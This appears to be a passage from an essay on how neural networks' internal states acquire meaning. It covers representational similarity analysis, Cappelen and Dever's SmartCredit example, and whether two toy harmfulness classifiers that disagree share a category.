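They also doubt that similarity would be enough. Two landscapes may be very similar except that one has a tiger in it, and much of the purpose of a mind is to notice that difference. A harmfulness classifier must also detect small but important differences whenever a harmful request closely resembles a harmless one.

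### Measuring similarity between networks

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tried to meet the demand for a comparison across different spaces. Their method compares only distances, not dimensions. They give both networks the same m inputs and record each network's hidden activity. Within each network, they compute the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances. They then correlate the two networks' lists of distances.

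Suppose two networks receive the same three inputs: a question about the weather, the frozen program and a request for help to hurt someone. Network A has one hidden unit, with activity 0, 1 and 3 for these inputs. Network B has two, with activity (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 6). The pairwise distances are 1, 3 and 2 in A and 2, 6 and 4 in B, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1, even though the networks differ in size and scale.

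Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied the method to small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded each sample in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. Three encodings represented the measured light intensities, one as decimals, one as binary digits and one as smooth bumps. The fourth, sequential encoding used only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. They trained five networks on each encoding, with different random starting weights. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and found that networks with fewer than three could not learn the task.

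| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and bump encodings | above 0.8 |
| Decimal encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal and sequential encodings, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it looks because the decimal and bump encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary one had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others, so it was the hardest test. In the first experiment its networks were only somewhat less similar to the rest, but in the second the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think that shorter training probably caused the fall. The result for different numbers of hidden units is stronger, because hidden activity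 had a correlation of only 0.23 with the inputs, so the networks were not simply copying them.

Churchland considered the experiment a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore reply that it compares patterns of neural activity, not meanings. Even if your concept of a rock matches mine on hardness, colour and weight, you may also believe that rocks are alive. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* likewise argues that the method does not solve the problem of individuals with different histories. That seems right, since every network learned to give the same five labels to the same samples, and none had extra knowledge like that of the person who has heard of Guadalajara.

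A more basic limitation is that a high correlation between two classifiers' distances does not show that they share a decision boundary. Networks A and B have perfectly correlated distances, but if A flags a text when its unit exceeds 0.5 and B does so when its second unit exceeds 4, then A flags the frozen program and B doesn't.

Researchers still compare networks by such distances, a method called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that this method can lead to wrong conclusions about how two systems work. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing measures and a lack of agreement on what it means for two neural systems to be alike. The same uncertainty affects claims that large models converge on shared representations.

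### What a credit score is about

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply theories of this kind to AI systems. Their main example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it represent that.

A diagram of the network does not help her, because it shows ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, none of them labelled "credit". The bank next explains that SmartCredit was trained on millions of old cases in which a human assessor had scored an applicant, and was adjusted until its scores resembled the assessors'. With other training data, the same program could have learned to detect political affiliation.

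Cappelen and Dever defend externalism about such systems, the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the system. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans and need to be made more abstract. For the category "high risk", they start from Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to something through a causal chain that leads back to it. On the corresponding view, SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because of its causal history. To choose between theories, they suggest asking which interpretation gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system.

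However, SmartCredit's training history leaves open whether its outputs are about applicants' risk or assessors' opinions of that risk. Its training scores tracked both, but they tracked the opinions more closely. If assessors had systematically underrated people in some occupation, a network that copied the habit would be wrong about risk but right about what assessors say. The same ambiguity arises for a harmfulness classifier, since its labels come from annotators. The encyclopedia's article on causal theories describes a similar problem with sight. A dog causes the thought of a dog by way of an image on the retina, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog rather than the image. Cappelen and Dever's guide favours reading the classifiers' outputs as being about risk and harm, because a bank or a platform learns more from those than from somebody's opinion of them.

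Later work extends the historical approach to language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and has a suitable history of selection. They stress that a system can meet both conditions without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Training is a natural candidate for this selection because it favours weight changes that reduce the loss.

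*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online post, points out that researchers who look for the meaning of a network's internal states are repeating the philosophers' project and face Dretske's problem with error. For example, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal that missed many harmful requests in two of their models. The signal may represent harm and often be wrong, or it may represent something narrower and be right. Correlation between the signal and harm cannot settle which, because a weak correlation is consistent with both readings.

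### Error or a different category

In the two-feature model, classifier A ended training with the weights (0.8, 0.2) and flags the frozen program, while classifier B ended with (0.2, 0.8) and does not. Both fit the training data perfectly. Either they learned the same category and A misclassifies the program, or they learned different categories and each classifies the program correctly according to its own.

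| Theory | Verdict on A and B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning period | Shared category, A wrong | Both developed to detect harmful texts |
| Learning period, after Fodor's objection | Different categories | The frozen program would have set off A during training too |
| Function acquired by learning | Shared category, no settled answer | Training changed both classifiers in the same way |
| Selection history | Shared category, A wrong | A flag serves its purpose only if the text is harmful |
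| Asymmetric dependence | Different categories | A's response to the frozen program does not depend on its response to harmful texts |
| Position in activity space | Different concepts | The distances between inputs do not match |
| Causal history of the labels | Shared category, A wrong | Both learned from people's use of "harmful" |

A rough test for asymmetric dependence is to lower both of A's weights by 0.5, to (0.3, −0.3), the smallest change that stops A flagging the harmful training example. The frozen program still scores 0.6, so A would still flag it without flagging the harmful example. By Fodor's standard, flagging the frozen program is therefore not a mistake.

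To compare positions in activity space, we can treat the two weighted features, w1·x1 and w2·x2, as each model's internal activity. Over the four possible inputs, the distances between pairs of inputs in A and in B have a correlation of −0.44. Over a sample of only copies of the two training inputs, the correlation would be 1. Like the rate of disagreement, this measure depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses, so A and B could appear to share a concept on ordinary inputs.

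On Dretske's later account, a disagreement between A and B can be a difference in meaning if an earlier training stage caused it, but not if a random seed did. Training changed the weights of A and B by the same amount, so the difference between them comes from their starting weights. If a random seed set those weights, the difference has no function. But if A had first trained on forum posts and B on requests in another language, each would have learned to rely on its own feature, and they would have different categories. The final weights, and every answer the classifiers give, would be practically the same in either case.

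Theories based on selection history or the causal history of the labels give the verdict that most users would expect, but that verdict depends on human purposes and human use of the word "harmful". When people have not settled whether a new kind of request is harmful, these theories imply that A and B share a category but do not determine which of them is right.

When A blocks a question about a frozen program, the person who asked it can complain without a theory of content, because people judge a filter by their own category of harm. Whether A has misapplied a shared category or learned a different one matters more for what the developer should do next. If A has misapplied a shared category, its mistakes should be scattered, and a vote among several runs may remove them. Jordan's image classifiers fit this case, since their errors on different photographs were almost independent. If A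 has its own category, its mistakes will follow a rule, and training it to apply that rule more reliably will produce more of them. The BERT classifiers that treated sentences as bags of words look more like this case, and the remedy was new examples that contradicted the rule.
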